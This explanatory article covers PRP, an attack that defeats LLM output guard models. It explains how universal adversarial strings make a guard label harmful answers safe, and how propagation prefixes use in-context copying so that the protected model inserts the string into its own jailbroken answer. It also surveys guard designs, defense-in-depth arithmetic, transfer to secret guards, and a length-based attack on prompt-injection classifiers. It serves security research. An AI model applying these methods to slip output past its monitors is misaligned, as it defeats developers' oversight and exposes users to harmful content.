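# Universal perturbations passed through a language model to fool its output guard

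## How one language model screens another's answers

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat assistant is a language model with extra training to hold useful conversations. Developers also train assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. This training fails often enough that many developers add a second model, called a guard model, which checks the first model's answers and blocks those it labels harmful. The first model is called the protected model, and the two together form a guarded system. *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) showed a way around the guard. One fixed string makes a guard label harmful answers as safe, and the attacker gets the protected model to include that string in its answer. Understanding the attack requires some idea of how a guarded system handles an ordinary request and why people had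 decent reasons to trust it.

### From request to answer or refusal

Suppose a user asks for an email that will trick bank customers into giving up their passwords. Usually the protected model declines, the guard finds nothing harmful in the refusal, and the user sees it. Now suppose the user wraps the same request in a story about a novelist who needs a realistic prop. A prompt like this, which gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse, is called a jailbreak. If it works, the protected model writes the email, but the system sends it to the guard before the user can see it. The guard labels the email harmful, and the system discards it and sends the user a stock refusal instead.

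Mangaokar and colleagues write this as a formula. Let $f$ be the protected model, so that $f(p)$ is its answer to the prompt $p$, and let $G$ be the guard, which outputs 1 for a harmful text and 0 for any other. The guarded system $g$ is then

$$g(p) = \begin{cases} f(p) & \text{if } G(f(p)) = 0 \\ \bot & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bot$ stands for the fixed refusal. Note that the guard's input is $f(p)$ and never $p$: this guard does not see what the user typed. Note also that the guard does not edit anything. An answer that passes reaches the user word for word, including any odd material in it. The formula assumes that the protected model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Deployed systems usually pick their words with some randomness, so in practice an attacker can send one prompt several times and hope for a better draw.

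A guard in this position is an output classifier. Input classifiers read only the request, and exchange classifiers read the request and answer together. Many current systems combine several of these, but the one PRP defeats is the simple output guard.

### Turning a text generator into a classifier

A language model has no built-in notion of a label. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To get a verdict out of it, the developer places the answer inside a template, a standing text that asks whether the enclosed passage is harmful and names the two words that the model may reply with. The software then compares the probabilities of those two words. With $T(r)$ for the template with the answer $r$ inserted,

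$$G(r) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } P(\text{No} \mid T(r)) > P(\text{Yes} \mid T(r)) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model's knowledge of what counts as harmful affects the verdict only through this comparison. A developer who wants a stricter guard can replace the comparison with a threshold and block an answer whenever "Yes" has a probability above, say, 0.2. The guard then catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. The share of harmless answers that a guard blocks is its false positive rate. A detection rate means little without this figure, because a guard could catch every harmful answer simply by blocking all answers.

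The model processes the developer's instructions and the answer under review as one sequence of tokens. Any text in the answer can therefore shift the two probabilities, even if it has nothing to do with harm.

Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tested the simplest version of the idea in *LLM Self Defense*. They asked existing models, without further training, whether a text contained harmful content. The guard could be a second copy of the model that wrote the text. The team collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, OpenAI's GPT 3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and had each model judge both sets. They also varied whether the question came before or after the text.

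| Guard | Model that wrote the answers | Harmful answers caught (text first) | Harmless answers blocked (text first) | Harmless answers blocked (question first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 3.5 | GPT 3.5 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT 3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 9% | 42% |
| Llama 2 | GPT 3.5 | 100% | 38% | 80% |

The order of the question and the text barely changed how many harmful answers the guards caught, but it greatly changed how often Llama 2 raised false alarms. With the question first, Llama 2 blocked over 40% of its own harmless answers, including one about how to open a spreadsheet. So the arrangement of the template can determine whether a model is usable as a guard.

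Phute and colleagues concluded that their method reduces the success of attacks to "virtually 0". Their table supports this, but the test was easy. They chose the harmful Llama 2 answers by hand and kept the explicit ones, which are presumably also the easiest to recognise. They tried to reproduce the best-known automated jailbreak of the time but could not get it to converge, and they did not try to fool the guard itself. The samples were also small. Finding no false alarms on 100 harmless answers is still consistent with a true rate of almost 3%, which would affect many users of a large service.

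Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, instead trained a model specifically for the job. They fine-tuned (further trained) the same small Llama 2 on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and answers that Meta's in-house red team had labelled. The model's prompt template contains a list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's. The first line of the output is "safe" or "unsafe". Each of these is a single token for Llama Guard, so the probability of that first token serves directly as a score. If the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories that the text violates.

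For some training examples, the team deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the correct label to "safe". This trains the model to rely more on the list it is given and less on any general idea of harm it learned earlier, so a company can change its policy by editing the template.

On answers from its own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.953 on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds (1 is perfect), while OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.769 and Google's Perspective API 0.699. This test favoured Llama Guard because the answers came from the same labellers and followed the same categories as its training data. On OpenAI's own moderation benchmark, which consists of prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's service 0.856. None of these scores measures resistance to an attack on the guard. Inan and colleagues listed as a limitation that Llama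 Guard, being a language model, may be vulnerable to injected instructions that alter or bypass its intended use.

It is unclear how the two designs compare under attack. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) found that Llama Guard failed on texts with adversarial suffixes, while simply asking a general model still worked. The paper also acknowledged that attacks on this simpler approach exist.

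### Guards in 2025 and 2026

Both designs are now historical, though their descendants are widely used. Meta built Llama Guard 3 on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists it alongside WildGuard, which uses Mistral 7B and judges the request, the answer, and whether the answer is a refusal. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) compares guards on six sets of labelled answers using F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalize both missed harm and false alarms. WildGuard averages 81.4 and Llama Guard 3 averages 70.5, while Llama Guard 4, though newer and larger, averages 68.9. Llama Guard 3's scores range from 45.2 on one set to 89.8 on another, probably in part because the datasets disagree about what counts as harmful.

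OpenAI's open-weight guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, goes further with editable policies. According to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*, it takes a written policy and a text as input and produces a verdict with the reasoning behind it.

The large developers run their own guards, which now differ somewhat from the formula above. Anthropic pairs real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks offline. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the output guard built for Anthropic, a streaming classifier that scores the answer at every token and can stop it midway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which judges the answer in the context of the request and flags only 0.05% of production traffic. OpenAI layers trained refusals, safety classifiers and offline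 detection, and for GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. It strengthened its protections again for GPT-6 Astra, which according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is its first model to reach the company's Critical level of cybersecurity capability.

### Why an ordinary jailbreak gets caught

Jailbreaks can disguise a request in different ways. Some use fiction or persuasion, and others append a string of apparent nonsense found by automated search. The guard checks only the answer, such as a phishing email. The attacker needs that answer in a form he can read and use, so the guard can read it too.

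Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the system returns a harmful answer. Mangaokar and colleagues measured it for GCG, the automated search for nonsense suffixes, against Vicuna-33B, an open chat model. GCG succeeded on 90% of requests without a guard and on 16% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 as a guard.

Another jailbreak, PAP, rewrites the request using persuasion techniques. Its success rate fell much less, from 88% to 64% in the same setting. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) suggest in *STACK* that this is because many harmful requests have an innocent reading, and PAP draws out answers that look like responsible advice but contain the harmful information. Their results fit this explanation. On a set of requests with no innocent reading, PAP's success rate dropped to zero against their best guarded systems,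 which screened both requests and answers. An output guard therefore protects less well when the harm in an answer depends on who is reading it than when the answer is openly harmful.

An attacker can't use the usual kind of automated search to find a prompt that beats both models at once. A search like GCG relies on gradients, which estimate how a small change to the prompt would change the probability of the desired output. With a guard in place, the attacker needs to change $G(f(p))$, the guard's verdict on the protected model's answer. The protected model writes that complete answer by choosing one token after another, and gradients do not pass through these discrete choices. Mangaokar and colleagues use this point to explain why existing attacks do not extend directly to guarded systems.

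An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it faces. GCG and PAP in their original form are not adaptive with respect to the guard, and a low success rate for such attacks is mostly a result of that. It does not show that guarded systems are safe against someone who sets out to defeat them. McKenzie and colleagues warn that evaluations with existing attacks may overestimate how robust a guarded system is.

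### What the attacker can reach

An attacker with more access to the guard can tailor an attack to it more closely. Mangaokar and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the guard's weights and can compute gradients on them. This is a realistic scenario, since anyone can download Llama Guard and a company may well be running it unmodified. With black-box access, the attacker can only send texts to the guard and observe its output, which in their experiments means the probabilities of the output tokens. With no access, the attacker can use the guarded system only as a whole, so he has to develop the attack on other models and rely on transfer, the tendency of an attack on one model to work on another.

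At every level they assume that the attacker cannot obtain the protected model's unscreened answers, because an attacker who could would have no reason to fool the guard.

McKenzie and colleagues also consider how well an attacker can tell the components apart. Some providers offer their moderation model as a separate service, so attackers can practise on it directly. In other cases, the interface reveals which stage blocked a request, which lets an attacker work on one stage at a time. McKenzie and colleagues give the interface to Claude Opus 4 as an example.

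### The case for layers

Defense in depth means layering several safeguards so that an attack must get past all of them. The practice is much older than language models. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) traces it through nuclear reactors, aviation, chemical plants and computer security, fields where failure has serious consequences, systems are complex and threats are uncertain. It is commonly pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where each slice has holes but an accident gets through only where the holes line up.

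Language model developers have taken up the idea. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all applied stronger safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out misuse for biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers increasingly deploy safety-trained models together with input and output filters, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

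The attraction is easy to state in numbers. If layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$, and the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss is the product of the $m_i$. Take a protected model that gives in to 10% of attacks and a guard that misses 10% of harmful answers. Together they let through

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01,$$

or 1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, push the same calculation further. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk, whereas ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion. If that were how things worked, nobody would need an excellent safeguard. A handful of mediocre ones would do, and mediocre safeguards are something the field knows how to build.

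Adding a second layer also seems to cause few extra false alarms. The layers' miss rates multiply, while their false alarm rates roughly add, so two layers that each block 1% of harmless traffic block at most 2% between them. A developer can also replace or retrain a guard without changing the protected model, which makes it easy to respond to a new kind of attack.

It is plausible, though still an assumption, that a model and its output guard fail independently. The protected model fails because someone has disguised a request. The guard reads the model's answer, where the disguise is gone, and its task is narrower because it does not have to be helpful, follow the user's instructions or keep up a conversation. There is no obvious reason why a trick that confuses the model would also confuse the guard.

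Sharma and colleagues tested a system on jailbreaks they had kept out of its training data. The model alone refused 14% of them, and with input and output classifiers the system refused over 95%. So of every 86 attempts that would have succeeded against the model alone, the classifiers missed fewer than five. That is a miss rate of under 6%, somewhat better than the 10% in the example.

Even on its own terms the calculation needs one correction, because attackers can try again. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the probability of at least one success in $N$ attempts against $n$ layers that each fail with probability $p$:

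$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N.$$

If two layers each independently let through 10% of attacks, a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, but 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. A third layer with the same rate lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%. A supporter of layering can take this as an argument for adding layers and limiting how often one account can try.

The weak point is elsewhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and the worth of a guard is harder to pin down than the product makes it look. What always holds, with or without independence, is

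$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{guard misses} \mid \text{model fails}).$$

The calculation uses the guard's miss rate on harmful answers in general as its last factor. The 10% in the example is the rate for answers that were not written to evade the guard. PRP targets this factor by using the protected model's failure to make the guard fail too.

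## Universal strings that make a guard model answer "safe"

The first stage of PRP prepares a fixed text that makes a guard miss almost any harmful answer. Let $D$ be that text, and let $D \cdot r$ be the answer $r$ with $D$ placed in front of it. Mangaokar and colleagues call $D$ universal for the guard $G$ if

$$G(D \cdot r) = 0 \quad \text{for every answer } r.$$

Nobody could verify that a string meets this definition, because a model can write an unlimited number of answers. In practice, an attacker settles for a string that works on nearly all harmful answers, since harmless ones would pass the guard anyway.

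### From a definition to a search

A verdict of 0 or 1 is a poor guide for a search. Almost every first guess at $D$ leaves the verdict at 1, and so do most small improvements. The probabilities behind the verdict are more useful, since they move a little with each change. Mangaokar and colleagues therefore take a small set $R$ of harmful answers and look for the string that maximises the average probability of the "not harmful" word:

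$$\max_D \; \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} P(\text{No} \mid T(D \cdot r)).$$

$T$ is again the guard's template, and for Llama Guard the word is "safe" instead of "No". The search repeatedly replaces parts of the string and keeps the replacements that raise this average.

A string can produce a high average probability of "No" and still fail on some answers. If the probability is 0.99 on nine answers and 0.1 on a tenth, the average is 0.90, but the guard still catches the tenth. Mangaokar and colleagues count a string as found only when it gets every answer in the sample past the guard.

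The sample contained 20 answers, all from a small open model without safety training. The attacker needs nothing from the protected model at this stage, and the whole attack depends on that.

### Why the string has to work on unseen answers

An attacker who fitted a string to one particular answer, rather than a universal one, would first need the text of that answer, and a guarded system withholds the answers he wants. A leaked copy wouldn't help much, because the protected model may word its answer differently the next time, especially if the new prompt also tells it to begin with a strange string.

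An attacker with a universal string does not need to know the protected model's answer in advance, so he can prepare the string beforehand and reuse it for every request. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that using such a string also takes no skill and no access to the target's internals, so whoever finds one can share it with anyone.

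Twenty answers can stand in for all the others because the same string goes in front of each one, so it can't be tailored to any single answer. A string that raises the average over 20 varied answers probably works through something they have in common, such as the template around them and the way the guard turns a text into a "Yes" or "No". New answers go through the same template and guard.

A string's success on the sample used to find it proves little, because the search selected for that success, so the string must also be tested on inputs the search never used. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used their suffix search, GCG, to fit one suffix to 25 harmful requests, then tried it on 100 others. On Vicuna-7B it succeeded on 100% of the original requests and 98% of the new ones, and on the 7-billion-parameter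 Llama 2 on 88% and 84%, so very little of the effect was specific to the sample. These attacks targeted chat models rather than guards, but the search is of the same kind.

### Why such strings exist

A guard model can't ignore gibberish at the top of a phishing email as easily as a human moderator would. It reads its instructions and the answer it is checking as one sequence of tokens, so the gibberish can shift the two probabilities that decide its verdict.

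One can write down how much a string has to achieve. Let

$$m(r) = \ln \frac{P(\text{No} \mid T(r))}{P(\text{Yes} \mid T(r))}$$

be the guard's margin on the answer $r$. The guard passes the answer when $m(r)$ is positive and blocks it otherwise. If the guard is 99% sure that an answer is harmful, the margin is about $-4.6$, and a string that adds 5 to it flips the verdict. If a string adds about the same amount whatever answer follows, and that amount exceeds the guard's confidence in its clearest cases, the string is universal.

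A stricter threshold does not help much. If the guard blocks whenever "Yes" has a probability above 0.2, the attacker needs a margin of about 1.4 instead of 0, which takes a somewhat stronger string.

A string may have a similar effect across different answers. In a standard language model the last step is linear, so each word's score is a weighted sum of the same internal state. The margin therefore depends only on how far that state lies along one fixed direction. Anything that reliably pushes the state along this direction favours "No", whatever else the text contains. This suggests that universal strings are possible, but it doesn't guarantee that a search will find one for a given guard. Older work on other classifiers provides better evidence.

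### From image classifiers to chat models

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that would change an image classifier's label when added to almost any photograph. They found one for each of six networks. Depending on the network, the pattern changed the labels of 78% to 94% of images not used to compute it. They normally computed a pattern from 10,000 images, but for one network, a pattern computed from 500 images changed the labels of over 30% of new ones. The dataset has 1,000 categories, so at least half of them had no images in that smaller sample.

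They also tested an explanation by computing the smallest change that would push each image across the classifier's decision boundary. The directions of these changes were strongly correlated and lay mostly in a small subspace. If they had been unrelated, no fixed pattern could have done much better than random noise. On one network, random noise of a given strength fooled the classifier on 10% of images, a random pattern from that subspace on 38%, and the optimised pattern on 85%.

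Text is harder to attack this way because words can't change by a small amount. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, avoided this problem by adding the same small vector to the numerical vector that represents each token inside a model. This lowered the accuracy of a classifier that judged whether a passage answers a question from 91.8% to 49.9%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it only to 91.5%.

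Mangaokar and colleagues cite this result as prior evidence that universal attacks on text classifiers exist. The precedent is loose because someone who can only type text cannot add a vector to a model's internal representations. When Gao and Oates converted their vector back into text, the resulting word swaps differed from sentence to sentence. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists their attack alongside two others, by Behjati and colleagues and by Wallace and colleagues, that use actual sequences of words and are closer to what PRP needs.

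Wallace and colleagues minimised a loss averaged over many inputs, the same kind of objective as PRP's. They cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% by putting the same three words in front of each review. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reported that five-token triggers lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and ten-token triggers to 0.4%.

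The most informative result in Wallace and colleagues' paper concerns models that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding a single negative word to the start of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the implied sentences as contradictions. That word had the strongest statistical association with contradictions in the training data. Other strongly associated words, taken from the data without any search, worked nearly as well. The attack exploited a shortcut the models had learned, which was to treat these words as evidence of contradiction.

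Wallace and colleagues mostly failed at the reverse attack, making contradictions look like implications. They suspect that the models treat overlap between the two sentences as a sign of implication, and a fixed word can't increase the overlap for every pair. If this is right, a universal string needs a cue for the desired label that does not depend on the rest of the input. A guard would be safe from such strings if its "No" depended on features that only a harmless answer can have, but training a guard on examples does not ensure this.

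Shortcuts of this kind also only partly explain why triggers work. When Wallace and colleagues attacked models that answer questions about a passage, triggers made from strongly associated words did only slightly better than a simple baseline, and much worse than optimised triggers.

Zou and colleagues brought the approach to chat models. Their suffixes maximise the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing to the request, in the hope that it will then comply. This target is indirect because the model might agree and then write something useless. A guard offers a more convenient target, because its whole decision is one word and the search can optimise that word's probability directly.

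### Transfer, and the value of a secret guard

An attacker with no access to the guard depends on transfer, meaning that a string found using other models also works on the guard. This can happen if the string exploits something the models share, which is plausible because models learn from overlapping data, many descend from the same base model, and some learn from another model's outputs.

In early studies, universal perturbations often worked on models they had not been fitted to. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern on one image network that fooled each of the five others on more than half of the images. Wallace and colleagues chose trigger words using two models and found that a third model, not used in the search, lost at least as much accuracy on implied sentences. Zou and colleagues fitted suffixes to open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families and tried them on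 commercial models. At least one suffix worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to PaLM-2 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT models may have been easier to attack because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's outputs.

A string can also overfit its source models. Zou and colleagues found that transfer to other models improved at first, then declined as the search continued. The usual remedy is to fit the string to several models at once, for the same reason it is fitted to several answers.

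In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested suffixes from the same search on 13 open models and got much less consistent results. The suffixes hardly ever worked on models whose safety training used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. On three of these models, the suffixes that Zou and colleagues' method produced on Vicuna and Guanaco did not increase harmful answers on average. Suffixes did not transfer even between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples were far more vulnerable, and most suffixes fitted to them also worked on new kinds of requests. A suffix that works on almost any input to one model can therefore fail on another.

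Meade and colleagues' results may not apply to guards, because they measured whether a chat model complies with a harmful request, while a guard only has to label a text. Mangaokar and colleagues fitted strings to four small Vicuna and Guanaco models and used them against guards built on GPT 3.5, Gemini-Pro and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The strings transferred well enough for the full attack to succeed on up to 88% of requests. Llama 2 is one of the model families that resisted transferred suffixes in Meade and colleagues' tests, possibly because its safety training focused much more on refusing requests than on judging other models' answers. However, the models differed in size, and nobody has run the two tests side by side.

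If transfer works this well, keeping the guard secret is weak protection, which Mangaokar and colleagues call "safety by obscurity". An attacker can prepare several strings on public models and needs only one to work. Secrecy still helps somewhat, because the attacker has to try the strings on the live system, where the provider may notice a run of blocked answers. A hidden guard may also happen to differ enough from public models to resist transferred strings, as the chat model Claude 2 mostly did. But that protection comes from the difference, and the provider can find out whether the guard differs enough only by testing it with transferred strings.

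### Lightweight guards in 2026

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. In *Overflip*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that some newer guards still have weaknesses that do not depend on what the input says. They tested nine small classifiers that developers use to screen prompts for jailbreaks or injected instructions. Their attack uses a fixed way of lengthening any prompt without adding new content, rather than a fixed string. They counted how many of 100 short malicious prompts a guard relabelled as benign once the prompts had grown long enough.

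| Guard | Developer | Parameters | Prompts relabelled as benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Meta | 86 million | 92% |
| Prompt Injection Sentinel | Qualifire | 395 million | 87% |
| Prompt Injection Jailbreak Sentinel v2 | Qualifire | 596 million | 39% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Meta | 22 million | 15% |
| DeBERTa v3 base prompt injection | Protect AI | 140 million | 8% |

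The other four guards never flipped. The highest figure needs some caution, because He and colleagues report that 71 of 92 prompts (77%) got through in a later experiment with the same 86-million-parameter guard.

Developers usually train such classifiers on short texts, often up to 512 tokens, and the flips came far beyond that length. He and colleagues found that the guard's attention concentrated on a few structural tokens, which presumably left the harmful words with less influence. They attribute much of the problem to a method of encoding word positions that blurs distances in long texts. This explanation is less convincing, because they inferred which guards use the method from how the guards behaved, and one of the guards that never flipped has the same listed architecture as the one that flipped most.

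The lengthened prompts remained usable. Of the 71 that passed the guard, GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 41 both before and after the change. For Llama 3.1 8B, the main text reports 33, but the appendix gives 13 and lists 33 as the number of prompts that the model refused both times.

The study tested only small input classifiers, so it doesn't show whether large guards that judge an answer are vulnerable too. To exploit this weakness in an output guard, an attacker would also have to get the protected model to write its answer in the lengthened form.

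## How the protected model puts the string into its own answer

The guard reads the protected model's answer but not the attacker's request. An attacker who has found a universal string $D$ therefore has to make the model write $D$ in the same answer as the harmful material. If he only types $D$ into his prompt, the model will usually answer without repeating it.

PRP treats getting the string into the protected model's answer as a separate problem from finding $D$, though one could imagine searching for a single prompt that does everything at once.

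### Why a direct search is hard

Such a search would look for a prompt $p$ for which $f(p)$ is harmful and $G(f(p)) = 0$. Searches like GCG fail here because gradients do not pass through the protected model's discrete choices. Suppose that at some point in its answer the protected model gives "the" a probability of 0.60 and "a" a probability of 0.40, and picks the more likely word. If a change to the prompt shifts these to 0.59 and 0.41, the model still picks "the". If the other words also stay the same, the guard receives the same text and computes the same probabilities. The word changes only when "a" becomes more likely than "the", and then the rest of the answer may change a lot too, because it continues from a different word.

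The guard's score is therefore flat as a function of the prompt, except for sudden jumps. A gradient measures slope, so it provides no information here. *Training Discrete Deep Generative Models via Gapped Straight-Through Estimator* (2022) likewise notes that any step that picks the highest-scoring option has zero gradient except where two options tie. A 300-token answer contains 300 such steps, each of which depends on the ones before.

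Mangaokar and colleagues call a direct extension of gradient-based attacks "not feasible" for this reason, which is slightly too strong. Researchers who train text generators face the same obstacle and have ways around it. One of them, which *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) describes, is the Gumbel-Softmax. It replaces the choice of one token with a weight for every token,

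$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((u_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((u_j + g_j)/\tau\right)},$$

where $u_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is random noise, and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a high temperature the result is a blend of many tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the weight moves to a single token, but at any temperature above zero a gradient exists.

This method is hard to use in practice because the attacker would be optimising against blended words that the real guard never receives. He would also need the weights of both models, but in PRP's setting he has no access to the protected model. Searching by trial and error, without gradients, is difficult too, because the guarded system returns the same stock refusal to almost every failed attempt, so the attacker can't tell which one came closest.

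### Propagation prefixes

PRP avoids the problem by never searching through both models together. Once $D$ exists, the attacker needs only a piece of text that makes the protected model start its answer with $D$. Mangaokar and colleagues call this text a propagation prefix. Writing $s$ for the prefix, and $s \cdot p$ for the prompt $p$ with $s$ in front of it, the definition is

$$f(s \cdot p) = D \cdot f(p) \quad \text{for every prompt } p.$$

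In words, the protected model writes $D$ and then gives the answer it would have given anyway.

A prefix can come close to this because of in-context learning, the tendency of language models to pick up a pattern from their prompt and continue it. Suppose a prompt contains four exchanges from a library's help desk, followed by a new question about renewing a card. The four earlier questions are all different, but every answer begins "Good morning from Harbour Street Library!" A capable model will probably open with the same greeting and then explain how to renew a card, even though nobody has stated a rule about greetings or changed the model's weights. PRP relies on the same tendency, with $D$ in place of the greeting.

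Since this tendency is so common among language models, the attacker can prepare the prefix without any access to the protected model.

### How a model copies nonsense

Unlike the greeting, which is ordinary English, a universal string is often gibberish, so a model that relied only on its training data would give its tokens almost no probability. Models copy it anyway, and researchers have partly explained how.

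Language models contain attention heads, components that let the model use earlier text when it predicts the next token. Some of them, called induction heads, specialise in repetition. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the basic case, in which a prompt contains the token A followed by B, A later appears again, and an induction head predicts B. This takes two layers. In the earlier layer, the position of B stores which token came before it. In the later layer, the induction head matches the second A to that stored token, and the model predicts the token at the matching position, which is B.

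In the library example, the place where an answer begins acts as A, and "Good" acts as B. Once the model has written "Good", the same mechanism supplies "morning", and so on to the end of the greeting. After the greeting, the old exchanges differ because each answers a different question. The model no longer has a single continuation to copy, so the new question presumably determines the rest. The result fits the definition of a propagation prefix quite well, with a fixed opening followed by an answer to the actual request.

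*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) stressed that induction heads rely on the text in the prompt rather than on the training data, so they can repeat arbitrary sequences. It also argued that they play a major role in in-context learning generally, but later work has complicated this claim. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), switching the heads off shows that they support in-context learning in small attention-only models, but the mechanism in larger models is more complex. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes them from function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. PRP depends only on the narrower, well-supported claim that models can copy a sequence that has just appeared in their context.

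Copying nonsense is still more easily disrupted than copying English. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models copy text by two routes. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. To separate the two routes, they gave models a list of ten items and had them continue a second list that repeated the items, translated them, or gave their synonyms or antonyms. They then disabled the heads that contributed most to one route or the other.

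Without its main token heads, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still copy and translate English words. When the team disabled 32 of these heads and prompted the model to copy whole sentences, it paraphrased them. Llama 3 8B, treated the same way, rewrote a Python loop as a shorter equivalent. The results were less clear for Pythia 6.9B, one of the four models.

A greeting can therefore take either route, and a small error in it does no harm, since "Good day from Harbour Street Library!" is still a greeting. A meaningless $D$ can only take the token route. If the model gets a token wrong, it produces a different meaningless string, which nobody has optimised against the guard.

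Current models copy nonsense very well when asked. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on strings of 30 to 3,000 characters. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly but did much worse on long runs of the same letter. When asked for strings of 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes too few, and sometimes nothing. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on deliberately repetitive inputs often fell well below 50% for the longer ones.

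Both papers connect these failures to how induction works. If the same few tokens occur at several places in a string and a different token follows each time, matching them does not determine what comes next. A propagation prefix mostly avoids this problem. It may contain $D$ several times, but every copy continues in the same way, so only repetition inside $D$ could make the next token ambiguous. A string of 20 tokens is also far shorter than the binary strings in Wen and colleagues' tests, which started at about 128 symbols.

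This suggests that copying is less of a bottleneck for PRP now than it was with 2024 models. The evidence is indirect because both studies explicitly asked the models to copy text. Neither tested whether a model reproduces a string without being asked, before an answer that its developer trained it to refuse.

### The proof that the stages combine

Let $p_0$ be a jailbreak that works on the protected model but not on the guarded system, so that $g(p_0) = \bot$. Now put the propagation prefix $s$ in front of the jailbreak. The two definitions give

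$$
\begin{aligned}
f(s \cdot p_0) &= D \cdot f(p_0) && \text{because } s \text{ is a propagation prefix for } D, \\
G(D \cdot f(p_0)) &= 0 && \text{because } D \text{ is universal for } G.
\end{aligned}
$$

The guard passes the answer, so $g(s \cdot p_0) = D \cdot f(p_0)$, and the user receives the harmful text with $D$ in front of it.

The proof shows why the attacker can work on the two stages separately. Once he has $D$, he can write $s$ without using the guard. The proof also shows that he still needs a jailbreak to make the protected model comply, since PRP only gets the resulting answer past the guard.

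The argument is valid, but Mangaokar and colleagues set themselves a slightly different goal. They define a successful attack as a prompt $p'$ for which

$$g(p') = f(p_0),$$

meaning that the guarded system returns exactly the answer the guard had blocked. The proof delivers $D \cdot f(p_0)$ instead, which is a different text unless $D$ is empty. For the attacker this makes no practical difference, because he can ignore the first line. A precise version of the goal would ask for an answer that contains $f(p_0)$.

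A more serious problem is the phrase "for every" in both definitions. No real model has a perfect propagation prefix. If one existed, the attacker could put it in front of a prompt twice, and applying the definition twice would give

$$f(s \cdot s \cdot p) = D \cdot D \cdot f(p).$$

Under the definition, a thousand copies of the prefix would have to produce a thousand copies of $D$, and with enough copies the answer would exceed any limit on its length. A real model that saw the same examples twice would most likely still write $D$ once. The objection is somewhat artificial, since no attacker needs a thousand copies, but it shows that the definition describes an ideal. Mangaokar and colleagues say that both of their constructions are approximations, and that the attack works only as well as these constructions do.

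The first equation assumes that the model copies $D$ exactly. If the model drops or changes a token, the guard receives a different string $D'$, which the proof doesn't cover. For example, if a string must add 5 to the guard's margin to flip a verdict, it might add only 3 with one token missing. $D'$ might still work if $D$ added more than was needed.

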